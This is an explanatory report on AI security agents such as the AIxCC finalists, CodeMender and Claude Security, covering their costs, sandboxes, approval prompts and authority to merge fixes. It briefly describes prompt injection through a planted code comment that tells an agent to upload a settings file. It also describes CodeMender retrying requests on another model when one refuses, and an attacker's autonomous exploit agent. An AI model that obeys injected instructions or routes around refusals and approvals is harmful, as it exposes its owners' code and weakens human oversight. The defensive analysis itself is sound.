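Each finalist could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on models, which comes to $945,000 for all seven. Together they spent about 38% of it. Zhang and colleagues give the spending for each team:

| Team | Cloud computing | Models | Final score |
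|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $73,900 (87%) | $29,400 (59%) | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | $18,500 (22%) | $21,100 (42%) | 219.4 |
| Theori | $20,300 (24%) | $11,500 (23%) | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | $63,200 (74%) | $12,200 (24%) | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | $54,900 (65%) | $2,900 (6%) | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $38,700 (46%) | $1,100 (2%) | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | $7,100 (8%) | $600 (1%) | 9.6 |

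No team used up either allowance, and five of the seven used less than a quarter of their model credits, so money did not limit these systems. The organisers intended this so that teams could try expensive techniques. Some teams spent little because their systems broke down, especially Lacrosse, whose system crashed.

Compute came closest to being a real constraint for Team Atlanta. The team might have been able to allow more than 30 minutes for each repair with more machines, but it had only 13% of its cloud budget left to pay for them.

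The ranking by score closely follows the ranking by model spending, with only Theori and FuzzingBrain out of order. It follows compute spending much less closely, since Trail of Bits came second with the second-smallest cloud bill. Trail of Bits concludes that language models are "money well-spent". That may be right, but success could also have increased spending, because a system that keeps working and finds more flaws has more crashes to diagnose and patch, so it sends more requests. Seven teams, several of whose systems broke down, are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

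Using cheaper models doesn't guarantee a small bill. Trail of Bits used mid-priced models but still had the second-largest model bill. The scoring formulas didn't include cost, so teams had little reason to save money except to avoid running out.

The competition's qualification round had much tighter limits than the final. Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* describes a limit of four hours, three moderately powerful machines and $100 in model credits for each target. In the final, $50,000 spread over 53 challenges came to about $940 each. Some challenges needed less than that. Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* reports that Buttercup found and patched a flaw in both challenges of the first practice round with about $1,000 of the $30,000 available. Buttercup then crashed badly in the second round.

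### The cost of a fix in the final

Carney puts the total cost of the final at $359,000, including the $82,000 for models. The remaining 77% went on cloud computing. (The teams' figures in the table add up to slightly less, about $355,000.)

DARPA publicised a much smaller figure, an average of $152 per "competition task", which could easily be mistaken for the cost of dealing with one vulnerability. Carney's slides define it as the cost per successful submission, whether a PoV, a patch, a verdict on an alert or a bundle. A team that proved a flaw, patched it and submitted a bundle linking the two therefore had three successes, and one flaw would produce 21 if all seven teams did the same.

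DARPA didn't publish a cost per repaired flaw, but dividing $359,000 by the 43 planted flaws that the systems patched gives about $8,300. Other divisors give very different results. Except for the $152, the figures below are calculations from the published totals:

| What counts as one result | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| A success as DARPA counted it | About 2,360, implied by the $152 | $152 |
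| A correct submission, without duplicates | About 430 | $830 |
| An accepted patch from any team | 99 | $3,600 |
| A planted flaw found by at least one team | 54 | $6,600 |
| A planted flaw patched by at least one team | 43 | $8,300 |

The gap between the first two rows is hard to explain because neither the slides nor DARPA's announcement gives the number of successes. DARPA may have counted duplicates, in which case Lacrosse's 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw would account for more than 60% of the gap. Alternatively, it may have calculated the $152 from model spending alone. That would imply about 540 successes, much closer to the 430, but $152 would still not be the price of a fix.

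The $8,300 per fix can also mislead, because it includes spending by seven systems that searched the same code, and a maintainer would probably run only one. Dividing each team's spending by its own accepted patches gives about $1,600 for Theori, $2,100 for Trail of Bits and $3,300 for Team Atlanta. DARPA gave Theori an award for spending the least per patched vulnerability. The figure was highest, at about $13,300, for 42-b3yond-6ug, which had the bug in its patch submissions. Counting the 12 patched flaws that the organisers hadn't planted would also lower the $8,300 to about $6,500.

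All these figures leave out the cost of developing the systems, which was far higher than the cost of running them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in model credits to support development for the final. That is $1.05 million in total, nearly 13 times the model spending in the final, though the teams may not have used it all. The top three teams also won $8.5 million in prizes. A project that adopts one of the open-source systems avoids the original development cost but still has to pay somebody to install and maintain the system.

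The figures also leave out human review, which can cost far more than generating the patch. When Zhang and colleagues tested two simple patching agents on the planted flaws, model usage cost $119.53 for Claude Code and $221.69 for MultiRetrieval, or about $4 and $7 per correctly patched flaw, including failed attempts. Manually checking the 110 plausible patches took two person-weeks, or about 44 minutes per patch, assuming a 40-hour week. Even at $50 an hour, that review would have cost $4,000, about 12 times the combined model bill.

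The two agents were cheap to run partly because they received a working PoV for every flaw. In the final, the systems had to find the flaws themselves, which probably accounted for much of the spending on cloud computing.

### Fifty-dollar searches

Chin and colleagues ran 24-hour searches with Team Atlanta's bug-finding programs on OSS-CRS, giving each search 16 cores of a single machine, 64 gigabytes of memory and $50 for models. This was a much smaller budget than in the competition, where the team's full system needed more than 20 virtual machines.

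If the researchers searched each of the eight projects once, the models cost at most $400, or $40 for each of the ten bugs found. By publication, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs and confirmed a fourth, but had not responded about the other six. Counting only the four confirmed bugs raises the maximum to $100 each.

These prices also leave out the searches' computing time, which could reach 3,072 core-hours, and the more than eight person-days spent adapting the programs to OSS-CRS. They leave out the researchers' time too, since they reviewed every patch by hand before sending it to maintainers. Nobody knows how many bugs the searches missed, and the researchers didn't repeat them with a larger budget, so it is unclear whether spending $500 would have uncovered more. But the results show that finding real flaws doesn't require a budget like AIxCC's.

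A small budget requires a spending cap. Chin and colleagues, citing Theori's published code, warn that a single run without a cap can cost more than $1,000 an hour. At that rate, $50 would last three minutes. This seems to be a peak rate, because Theori spent only $11,500 on models in the entire 143-hour final. At $1,000 an hour, that would have lasted less than 12 hours.

### Whether it is cheaper than a bug bounty

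DARPA compared its $152 with bug bounties, the rewards that companies and projects pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. It said bounties range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. This makes the systems look far cheaper, but a bounty normally pays for a previously unknown flaw, while one of DARPA's successes could be a verdict on an alert, or a PoV for a planted flaw that six other teams had also found.

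The 25 unplanted flaws in Zhang and colleagues' count are a closer match. If the whole $359,000 had gone on finding them, each would have cost about $14,400. That overstates the cost, because the same money also paid for finding and patching the planted flaws, but it is still well within DARPA's range for bounties. Many of the 25 only made a program crash or run out of memory, so they would probably have earned small bounties.

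The owner of an AI system pays for searches that find nothing, whereas a researcher working for bounties earns nothing from them. But a bounty usually buys only a report, while these systems can also write the patch. Neither price includes the maintainers' time. The curl project closed its bounty programme after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers.

The $50 searches suggest that AI can find some flaws for less than a typical bounty, at least before labour and computing costs. DARPA's $152 figure measures something else, so it isn't evidence for this.

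### What CodeMender and Claude Security cost

CodeMender will charge by the token once its preview ends, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender*. The other product already charges this way.

Customers can control CodeMender's costs by choosing a model. The default is Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the alternatives are two older Flash models and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel say this choice lets customers balance cost, speed and depth. CodeMender can also display a running token count, and Google's billing reports show the total. Google Cloud's overview describes these ways to monitor spending but doesn't mention a way to cap it.

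The four-minute sample run in that overview used 40,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens. Its total of 60,000 tokens probably includes 8,000 for the model's internal reasoning. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million tokens of output and reasoning. At those prices, the sample run would cost about 32 cents. Searching a large codebase could take many such runs, and the sample doesn't show whether this run found anything.

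Claude Security has no platform fee, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*. Customers pay for the tokens used in scans and related work, such as writing the threat model and checking fixes. Scans use one of Anthropic's Mythos models, and customers can't choose a cheaper model for them. Claude Security may use other models for simple jobs, such as listing a folder's contents. Customers can reduce the cost by limiting a scan to certain folders or by pausing a project.

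The timing of scans is now less predictable. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic retired the version of Claude Security that ran scans on a schedule. The new version regularly checks for changes and decides when to scan and whether to cover the whole project. Most projects with an active schedule switched automatically. Customers can set a separate spending limit for Claude Security and see its daily cost. Eligible companies received up to $25,000 a month in free credits for two months, so some may not see their full costs until 2027.

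It is unclear what happens to a scan that reaches the spending limit halfway through. For Claude Enterprise in general, Anthropic's *Giving admins more visibility and control over Claude spend* describes warnings at 75% and 90% of a company's limit, so that administrators can raise it before anyone loses access mid-task. The retired version of Claude Security refused to start a scan unless the customer had at least $600 left, according to Classmethod's *I tried doing vulnerability scanning, detection, and remediation all in one go*. This minimum applied even to the small demonstration program in Classmethod's test, so it was probably a reserve against an unexpectedly long scan rather than an estimate of the scan's price.

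Anthropic also offers a plugin that scans code from a developer's computer, and these scans count against the limits of an existing subscription. Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities* says the plugin shows the relative cost of scanning the whole repository or part of it, and starts only after the developer confirms. Neither Google's nor Anthropic's pricing information gives a cost per confirmed flaw or accepted fix, so customers have to calculate it from their own bills and results.

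## What an agent may run and reach while it works

A spending cap limits the bill, but an agent can delete a folder or leak a private codebase for a few cents. Its operator therefore also has to decide which commands it may run, which files it may open and which machines it may contact.

### Why these agents need containment

To test a suspected flaw, an agent first has to build the program, and the build script, which the operator may never have read, can run almost any command on the machine. The agent then makes the program fail on purpose, and a program with corrupted memory can behave unpredictably. CodeMender also runs a proof-of-concept exploit, a small attack that shows whether someone could use the flaw.

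Many of these agents work on a developer's computer, alongside private source code, passwords and access keys. They also read text that strangers wrote, because a codebase contains comments, documentation and often whole libraries copied from elsewhere. A language model can't always tell information from instructions, so if a comment in a copied library contains an instruction to upload a settings file, the model may try to do it. Security engineers call this prompt injection.

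No single boundary protects against all of these risks. Blocking network connections would keep the settings file from leaving the computer even if the model followed the instructions in the comment, but it wouldn't stop a faulty build script from deleting the file.

### The short list of services in the AIxCC final

Nobody could approve or refuse a command during the AIxCC final, so the organisers relied on an isolated network, where a system could reach only the competition's interface, the language models and the build components.

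The systems in the contest had no route to anyone else's servers, which limited the harm they could do to outsiders by mistake. This isolation also kept the contest fair by preventing them from looking up fixes or getting help.

The list didn't stop a system from exhausting its own machines, as Lacrosse's did. It also didn't keep the source code secret, because the systems sent code to the model providers. That was harmless with open-source projects, but a company with private code would have to trust the provider.

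Zhang and colleagues describe the semifinal environment as a highly constrained sandbox, a closed area where a program can run without affecting anything outside. With fewer teams to manage in the final, the organisers relaxed the restrictions and let each team set up its own system on Microsoft's cloud.

### Separate containers and a separate place to rebuild

OSS-CRS can run several systems on one computer, so it keeps them apart by putting each in its own containers. A container gives a program its own files and network connections, but shares the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine.

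Each system also has its own network and can't contact the others directly. They exchange only files. A system puts its PoVs, patches and fuzzing seeds in a private outgoing folder, and a separate program copies them to a shared folder that the other systems can read. If one system crashes, the rest can keep working and use whatever it has already shared.

Chin and colleagues give mostly practical reasons for this design. It prevents clashes over network ports, stops one system from taking all the bandwidth, and makes comparisons between systems fairer. It also improves security, because a system that goes wrong can't send commands to other systems. That system can still pass them a harmful file, such as a PoV, so the receiving system needs its own container for running the file.

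A patching agent sends only its proposed change to a separate rebuild environment, which restores a saved copy of the compiled project, applies the change and recompiles. The agent can then have the environment rerun the PoV and the project's tests. Starting every attempt from the same clean copy keeps a patch that breaks the build from affecting the next attempt, but it doesn't ensure that a patch is correct.

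An earlier version of OSS-CRS put each system inside one large container with smaller containers nested inside. Chin and colleagues abandoned that design because it complicated debugging and resource limits. The replacement needs explicit network rules to keep the systems from contacting each other, a tradeoff they considered acceptable.

### CodeMender's sandbox and approval prompts

CodeMender builds programs and tests exploits only on machines that the customer manages, according to Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed*. Any damage from an exploit test would therefore occur on the customer's machines.

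When the public preview began in July 2026, the main built-in protection was a person. CodeMender asked for confirmation before it wrote to the disk or ran a command. Customers could also put it in a container or a virtual machine, which has its own operating system and is more isolated than a container. CodeMender's own sandbox came two weeks later. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* and the coverage of the launch give this sequence:

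| Control | Status |
|---|---|
| Approval of file writes and commands | Shipped on 21 July, on by default |
| Encryption and routing through the customer's private network | Available at launch |
| Built-in sandbox | Shipped on 4 August, off by default |
| Sandbox on by default | Changed on 12 August |
| Stricter block on reading folders next to the repository | Shipped on 14 September |
| Audit logs, identity management and a choice of where data is stored | Announced in July for a later date |

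In November, Pogorelec reported the sandbox, the optional isolated virtual machine and the human checks as new controls. According to the release notes, customers already had the human checks in July and the sandbox in August.

According to Google Cloud's *Install and configure the CLI*, a manual from August, commands in the sandbox can use only the folder the customer wants scanned, CodeMender's own working folder, the computer's temporary folder and any others the customer adds. If a command tries to write elsewhere, the sandbox redirects the data to temporary memory and the real disk stays unchanged. This limits the damage from a bad build script, though it can still damage files in the permitted folders.

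The sandbox also blocks all outgoing connections by default, so a command can't send private code to outsiders. But many builds download components from the internet, and these builds fail unless the customer has already fetched them. Google initially left the sandbox off for this reason, then turned it on eight days later. In August, customers could only block or allow all connections. They couldn't permit just a few named sites, as the AIxCC organisers had done, so a customer who allowed connections for one download lost the protection against leaks.

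Google recommends the sandbox for everyday work but acknowledges that it gives weaker protection than a full virtual machine. The sandbox relies on the computer's own operating system to contain commands. A virtual machine depends on it much less, but it starts slowly, uses more of the computer's resources and can't work directly with the developer's local tools.

CodeMender tests a repair on a copy of the source code inside the sandbox, according to Google Cloud's *Fix code vulnerabilities and manage diffs*. By default, the developer must then confirm each change to the real files. The copy protects the developer's work from failed attempts, but not from a bad patch that passes the tests.

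Unlike a fixed rule, approval can stop a harmful action that nobody thought to forbid in advance, but it depends on someone paying attention. The sample run in CodeMender's manual averaged one tool step every 16 seconds. If half of those steps needed approval, a developer would have about half a minute to judge each one, and a scan of a large codebase could require hundreds of approvals. Many people would probably start approving steps without reading them.

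No one is present to answer CodeMender's prompts in an automated build pipeline, so customers can turn them off. According to Google Cloud's late-November documentation for exploit tests, commands then stay inside the sandbox. By default, CodeMender also still enforces its folder limits and a list of forbidden commands. In that setting, these limits restrict what the agent can do, as the restricted network did in the AIxCC final.

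### Permissions, data and logs

A CodeMender user needs a Google Cloud role to start and manage sessions. A settings file on the user's computer, rather than that role, controls which folders the agent can use there, which types of file it scans and whether it must ask before acting. A company that wants the same limits for all its developers therefore has to check these settings as well as its list of authorised users.

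The sandbox's network block applies to the commands the agent runs. CodeMender itself still sends Google file contents or snippets, findings, proposed patches and command results. Google Cloud says it doesn't upload full repositories. But a default scan goes through the chosen folder file by file, so scanning a whole repository could send Google much of the code in pieces.

Google keeps session data, including code snippets, for up to seven days so that customers can resume an interrupted scan, though they can delete it sooner. In its launch announcement, Google Cloud promised "zero retention of source code data", which is true only if data from active sessions doesn't count. Google also says that its engineers can't read customers' data and that it never trains models on their code. Customers have to trust Google on these points, but they can test for themselves whether the sandbox blocks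 a connection.

Logging was less developed. At the July launch, Infosecurity Magazine and Constellation Research both listed audit logs among the features still to come, and the release notes up to 18 September list no such logs for CodeMender. The notes do describe session statistics, such as the number of tool calls, the duration and the tokens used. A company can use these to spot an unusually long or expensive session, but not to see what each command did or who approved it. An audit log would help a company work out what had happened after an accident. Since Google deletes its session data within a week, a company that noticed a problem later would have to rely on its own records.

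### Who may use the strongest models

The boundaries above mainly protect the agent's owner. Google and Anthropic also restrict who may use their strongest security models, to protect everyone else from misuse. A model that can prove to a maintainer that a flaw exists can do the same for an attacker. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives this as the reason for offering advanced models first to defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies, so that they can strengthen their defences before new threats arrive.

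On 21 July, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners to use through CodeMender. By September, the Fairwind Program had more than 650 partners and a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. In October, Google also gave vetted defenders first access to Gemini 4 Carbon, according to *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026).

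By mid-November, CodeMender supported two versions of Carbon. The ordinary version may refuse to write exploits or verify vulnerabilities, while Fairwind partners can use a more permissive one. When the ordinary version refuses, CodeMender retries the request on Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber if the customer has access to it, and otherwise on Gemini 3.8 Flash, the general model it uses by default. Google says verification works best with a cyber model, so customers outside the program may find it harder to confirm that a flaw is real.

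Anthropic likewise limits Project Glasswing to selected organisations. The company's Cyber Verification Program lifts some default restrictions on models such as Claude Opus 5 for organisations it has verified. Google Cloud began offering the program in preview on 14 September. Verification could reach more defenders than a list of chosen partners, but a volunteer who maintains a project alone may not qualify as an organisation.

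The main objection to such restrictions is that they leave out unvetted defenders. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) points out that most organisations couldn't use the model, and that Google had published neither its selection criteria nor a date for general release. A small software company therefore couldn't tell whether it was eligible or how long it might wait. Attackers can target organisations other than the 650 partners if those organisations run weaker software.

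Google replies that any of its cloud customers can use CodeMender with publicly available models, and it plans to give more partners access to the restricted ones. It is uncertain how much customers without that access lose in the meantime. In Google's test on V8, the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash was not far behind the Cyber version. But that test covered only one program, and the gap may be wider for patching, where only restricted models received the top rating in November's survey of model capabilities. The technology company Thales, a Fairwind partner, said its early evaluation of CodeMender showed the potential to cut discovery time by more than 95%. That figure doesn't separate the benefit of a restricted model from that of CodeMender itself.

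Some defenders can benefit from a restricted model without using it directly. The Apache Software Foundation, for example, took part in Project Glasswing on behalf of its projects. This is a sensible compromise because the projects get the findings while the model stays with a vetted organisation. This arrangement helps established projects most, since new or obscure ones may have no foundation to apply for them.

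## Who may submit and merge a fix

A patch that has passed its checks helps nobody while it stays in a sandbox. What happens next depends on how much authority the agent has over the project. There are five levels. In the picture viewer, an agent might:

1. report the flaw, by telling the maintainers that a long caption overflows memory
2. propose a patch, by sending them the missing length check as a diff (a list of lines to remove and add), which they would have to apply themselves
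3. open a pull request, which puts the change in the project's own queue, ready to merge
4. merge the change into the official code
5. deploy it, by putting the corrected program where people run it, as a new release or an update to a server

Anyone can read a pull request on a public repository, so one that patches an open flaw shows attackers where the flaw is. OSS-Fuzz avoids this by attaching CodeMender's patches to its private vulnerability reports.

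A merged fix doesn't protect users until someone deploys it. SQLite's developers fixed the first flaw Big Sleep found on the day they heard about it, and it never affected users because it had not yet reached an official release (Google Project Zero, 2024). If it had been in a release, users would have stayed exposed until they installed a new version, even with a same-day fix.

Anyone can report a flaw to an open-source project, but only its maintainers can grant permission to merge. Google, for example, can't authorize CodeMender to merge patches into FFmpeg. A company can grant an agent that permission in its own repositories, so vendors' rules on merging matter most there.

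### How far each system goes alone

Most of these systems don't open pull requests, and Big Sleep's findings need human review before they are even reported. According to TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues*, the agent found and reproduced each of its first 20 flaws by itself, but a human expert checked that they were worth reporting.

The table shows the furthest level each system reaches before a person has to approve something.

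| System | Furthest level without approval | Next decision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Grand Challenge systems | Deploy, inside the contest | None | DARPA, August 2016 |
| AIxCC finalists | Propose a patch, to a scoring service | None during the round | Zhang and colleagues, 2026 |
| Big Sleep | None (drafts a report) | An expert reviews the finding | TechRadar, on the first 20 reports |
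| CodeMender, research version | None (drafts a patch) | A Google researcher reviews it before the project sees it | Popa and Flynn, October 2025 |
| CodeMender in OSS-Fuzz | None (drafts a patch) | A Google engineer reviews it before the project sees it | Kilian and Ingram, July 2026 |
| CodeMender for companies | Propose a patch | A developer approves it before it enters the repository | Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, July 2026 |
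| Claude Security | Report | A user starts the fix and reviews the patch | Anthropic, December 2026 |
| OSS Scanner | Propose a patch | A maintainer decides whether to merge it | Anthropic, October 2026 |
| Big Sleep and CodeMender on Google's own code | Apparently not published | Apparently not published | Google, undated |

An agent that only reports flaws leaves maintainers to fix them. FFmpeg's maintainers complained publicly after Big Sleep found a bug in code for playing video from a 1995 computer game. According to the It's FOSS article *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, they questioned whether trillion-dollar companies should use AI to find flaws in volunteers' code without providing fixes.

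Google now sends fixes with some of its reports, but its staff read them first. In October 2025 it was gradually increasing the number of CodeMender patches so that it could respond to feedback from open-source developers. Kilian and Ingram call the engineers' review of OSS-Fuzz patches a temporary measure for the beta phase. Maintainers would still decide what to merge after the review ends, but they may receive patches that no person has read, as they already can from OSS Scanner.

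Some projects don't want such patches. Kilian and Ingram say that many developers have published rules on AI contributions to limit the work of reviewing them. Google checks each repository's guidelines first and withholds its patches if the project restricts AI-written code. Projects can also opt out by changing a setting in OSS-Fuzz. A project that refuses the patches presumably still gets the crash reports.

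The company version of CodeMender shows its patches to the customer's developers as diffs. Google Cloud says the agent never automatically applies a patch to version control or pushes code to a production repository. But CodeMender can also run unattended in a build pipeline, where customers can turn off its approval prompts, and a customer could probably write a script that commits its patches. Google's promise covers only the agent's own actions, and the customer is responsible for any automation around it.

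Another agent may also order a fix. In Google's AI Threat Defense package, an agent from the cloud security platform Wiz directs CodeMender to write and test patches, but a developer must still approve them. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel describe the long-term aim as a "self-healing" development cycle, in which agents secure, check and patch code before it goes into use. They don't say whether developers would still approve each patch.

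Claude Security now writes a patch only after a user clicks "Fix" to open a session. An earlier version, which Anthropic described in June 2026, wrote a patch for each confirmed finding and put it on a branch, a separate copy of the code, ready for review. Companies can give colleagues the "View" role, which lets them read findings but not start fixes.

Anthropic's plugin for developers' own computers has a similar rule. One agent drafts the patch in a scratch copy of the repository and another reviews it. The user receives the patch only if the reviewer can vouch that it fixes the finding, adds no new vulnerability and leaves the program's behaviour otherwise unchanged. If not, the user gets a note explaining why. The plugin never applies a patch automatically, but the user can ask Claude to apply it and open a pull request.

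Claude Security does have one kind of authority that the five levels leave out. When the relevant code changes, Claude checks the finding again and, if the check passes, marks it as fixed without a person's approval. A patch that removes only the symptom could therefore take a real flaw off the list, although a later scan that found the flaw again would normally open a new finding.

Coding agents that write new features go further and prepare pull requests themselves. GitHub now scans the code these agents write for vulnerabilities, unsafe dependencies and exposed passwords, according to its *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026). If the scan finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before finalising the pull request. An agent can repair flaws alone fairly safely at this stage, because the faulty code has not yet entered the project. *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic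 Wants AI Guarding the Merge* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude Security can also add its findings and suggested fixes to pull requests on GitHub from December 2026.

### Machines that deployed their own patches

The oldest systems had the most authority. In the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, machines deployed their own patches without human approval. DARPA says they had to find and patch flaws within seconds, at a time when analysts estimated that such flaws went unrepaired for ten months on average. Mike Walker, the programme's manager, was "amazed" at how quickly the machines patched software that was new to them.

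The machines could deploy patches as soon as they wrote them because nobody depended on the programs, which existed only for the contest. A patch that broke a program would have harmed only the team's chances. There were also no maintainers to persuade and no official code to merge into.

AIxCC moved to real open-source projects and, unlike the 2016 contest, did not let the competing systems deploy their patches. Finalists sent patches to a scoring service, which did not pass them to the live projects during the round. When the systems found flaws that the organisers hadn't planted, people reported them to the maintainers afterwards. The 2016 contest is evidence that machines can deploy patches very quickly, but neither contest tested what happens when machines deploy patches to software that people use.

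### Whether it has happened outside a contest

There seems to be no well-documented public case of an AI agent merging its own security fix into a live project without a person's approval. Such merges may still happen in private repositories, since companies would have little reason to announce them and outsiders would probably hear about them only if something went wrong.

On 6 November 2026 the monitoring company Dash0 released a feature that uses AI evaluators to score every pull request and approves those that meet the customer's rules. According to Dash0's *AutoMerge approves your pull requests*, the feature starts in a trial mode, in which it only comments on what it would have decided. Dash0 presents it as a tool for code changes in general, but it could presumably approve security fixes too, since they are also pull requests.

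Companies are also marketing autonomous AI fixes specifically for security. Techstrong Learning's vendor-sponsored webinar *Should You Allow Fully Autonomous AI Remediation?* describes a new sales pitch in which the AI both finds the bug and ships the fix.

Automatic updates to dependencies, the outside libraries a program uses, come closer to an everyday example. If the picture viewer uses a library to decompress images, and the library's maintainers release a security fix, a bot can open a pull request that switches the viewer to the new version. Some teams let software merge these requests. The viewer then gets a fix that none of its own maintainers has approved, though the library's maintainers have usually reviewed it.

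Even this can go wrong through a simple setup mistake. Mikhalev (2026), writing in *AI Agent Governance* about running more than a hundred repositories as a single engineer, warns that a documented method of automatic merging accepts changes even when their checks have failed.

### The argument from speed

The main argument for automatic merging is that attackers no longer wait. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Blum and Vanderlee, November 2026), from Google's threat intelligence group, reported that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to autonomous multi-agent systems.

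Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that Google found a program called exploit_agent on an attacker's exposed server, alongside data stolen from victims. The program continuously compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch to work out what the patch fixed. It then writes and runs an exploit with no person involved. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen attackers use any fully autonomous system of this kind against real targets.

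Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to work out a flaw from its patch than to look for unknown flaws, because a patch gives them much less code to search. It can also be very fast. After two flaws in PaperCut's print management servers were disclosed, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Four days after the disclosure, the security company GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations, probably also with exploits written by language models. Attackers had been exploiting the flaws before the disclosure, so faster patching could not have prevented every attack.

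This is a good argument for deploying fixes quickly, but a weaker one for merging them quickly. An attacker can't compare two versions until the second one is public. Suppose the picture viewer's maintainers merge the length check on a Monday and release a new version the following Monday. An attacker who needs one day to write an exploit has it by Tuesday, six days before any user can install the fix. If an agent had merged the patch the Friday before and the release date had stayed the same, the attacker would have had three more days.

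Faster merging helps if attackers have found the flaw on their own, since they can use it for as long as the review lasts. It also helps if the release follows immediately. But releases may become a bottleneck too. CNCF, the foundation that looks after much of the open-source software behind cloud services, predicts in *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) that a large volume of patches will heavily strain the world's release, upgrade and compliance systems.

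The number of fixes is another reason to automate. OpenSSF (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026. Reviewers in Zhang and colleagues' study needed 44 minutes per patch. At that rate, one person would need nearly eight weeks of full-time work to read 423 patches. Mozilla can divide this work among many engineers, unlike a volunteer who maintains a library alone.

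### Wrong patches, responsibility and trust

The strongest objection to merging without a person's approval is that many patches are wrong even after they pass every automatic check. Studies by Zhang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues found that 38% to 48% of such patches were wrong, and a person's review is often the only step that could catch them. Attackers also move quickly, and they can use a public patch that fixes only part of a flaw to find the rest. An agent that merges such a patch within minutes may leave users less safe than if it had done nothing.

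*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, the full paper on 1Password's study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, goes further and concludes that highly automated repair is currently more likely to change a program's behaviour, add a vulnerability or hide one than to fix the flaw. Six unusually hard flaws and disputed grading don't support so broad a conclusion. It is easier to accept the paper's advice to keep the models tightly constrained, under skilled engineers who know the codebase. OpenSSF likewise tells developers never to trust AI patches blindly, and to require both automated tests and human review before merging.

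The weaknesses of human review are better reasons to improve it than to remove it. People merge wrong fixes too, as the Linux kernel's maintainers did for one of the flaws in 1Password's study, and a reviewer who approves a patch without reading it delays the fix without making it safer.

TechTrenches' *AI Finds the Holes* argues that the model that reported a finding can't also approve it, and that only an engineer who already knows the code can tell whether the danger is real. A separate reviewing agent, like the one in Anthropic's plugin, partly addresses this, but it may share the first agent's blind spots. Techstrong Learning objects that letting an agent deploy code on its own breaks with decades of change management, the practice of controlling and approving changes to working systems. If an automatic merge causes an outage, whoever wrote the merging rule will most likely be held responsible,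 even though they may never have seen the change.

Open-source maintainers usually give merge permission only to people whose work they have come to know over months or years. An agent has difficulty earning trust this way because its owner can replace the model inside it. CodeMender's default model was Gemini 3.5 Flash when the company version launched in July 2026, but Google Cloud's documentation later listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as the default. The newer model is probably better, but a maintainer who was happy with the July patches could no longer rely on that experience to predict the new model's mistakes.

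### Limits on what merges automatically

A middle course is to let software merge only certain changes. DevToCash's *Build a Dependency Update Triage Agent* (2026), a tutorial on a technology blog, gives a detailed example. Fixed rules decide whether to merge an update, ask a person or hold it. A language model only reads the release notes, looks for signs that the update changes how the library behaves, and quotes the relevant line. The agent never merges:

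- a major new version of a package
- a package published less than three days ago
- an update whose automatic checks have not passed

The three-day wait gives other people time to notice if an attacker has slipped malicious code into a release. But the researchers needed less than three days to write exploits for PaperCut's flaws, so under these rules an urgent security fix would have to wait or go to a person when it was needed most. A team could exempt security fixes, but then an attacker could label a malicious release as one.

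Such rules would be harder to write for patches that an agent has just produced. A library's version number roughly indicates how much has changed, and other users may already have tried the new release. A new patch has no version number or earlier users, and its size is a poor guide to its risk. For example, the picture viewer patch that rejects only a caption length of 200 is a single line.

Better checks could make more patches safe to merge automatically. *Welcoming OSS-CRS to OpenSSF*, from daily.dev, says that OSS-CRS, the framework for running the AIxCC systems, can combine patches from several systems to improve the chance of a correct one, but that human review is still needed. OpenSSF recommends turning every fixed vulnerability into a permanent test or fuzzing harness, so that a later change can't reintroduce it unnoticed. It also recommends requiring a person's approval for risky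 actions and having a way to shut the agent down.

A team can also revert a bad merge. This is quick if the program runs on the team's own servers, but much slower if thousands of users have installed it, because each of them needs another update. Reverting a security fix also reopens the original flaw, which attackers can now find by reading the patch. Automatic merging is therefore easiest to defend for a company's own online service, where the same team can deploy a fix within minutes, watch for errors and replace it. Maintainers of a widely used open-source library have the weakest case for it, because they can't see most of the programs that a bad patch would break.

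## Disclosure and the people who review the findings

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to the software's maintainers and publishing the details only after a fix or a set period. Finders use it so that maintainers have a chance to fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. People do most of the disclosure work, and AI agents have given them far more of it.

### From a raw finding to a public record

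After a scan, someone first has to remove duplicate findings, which is easy to get wrong. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company found many duplicates among the flaws it had already reported. It stopped counting these and some findings it had withdrawn, and its total of reported flaws was lower in November than in October.

In triage, a reviewer reproduces each remaining flaw, decides whether it is real and rates its severity. The finder then reports the confirmed flaws privately, for example through a repository's reporting channel on GitHub. *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) says that more repositories are opening these channels and that researchers are using them at record scale.

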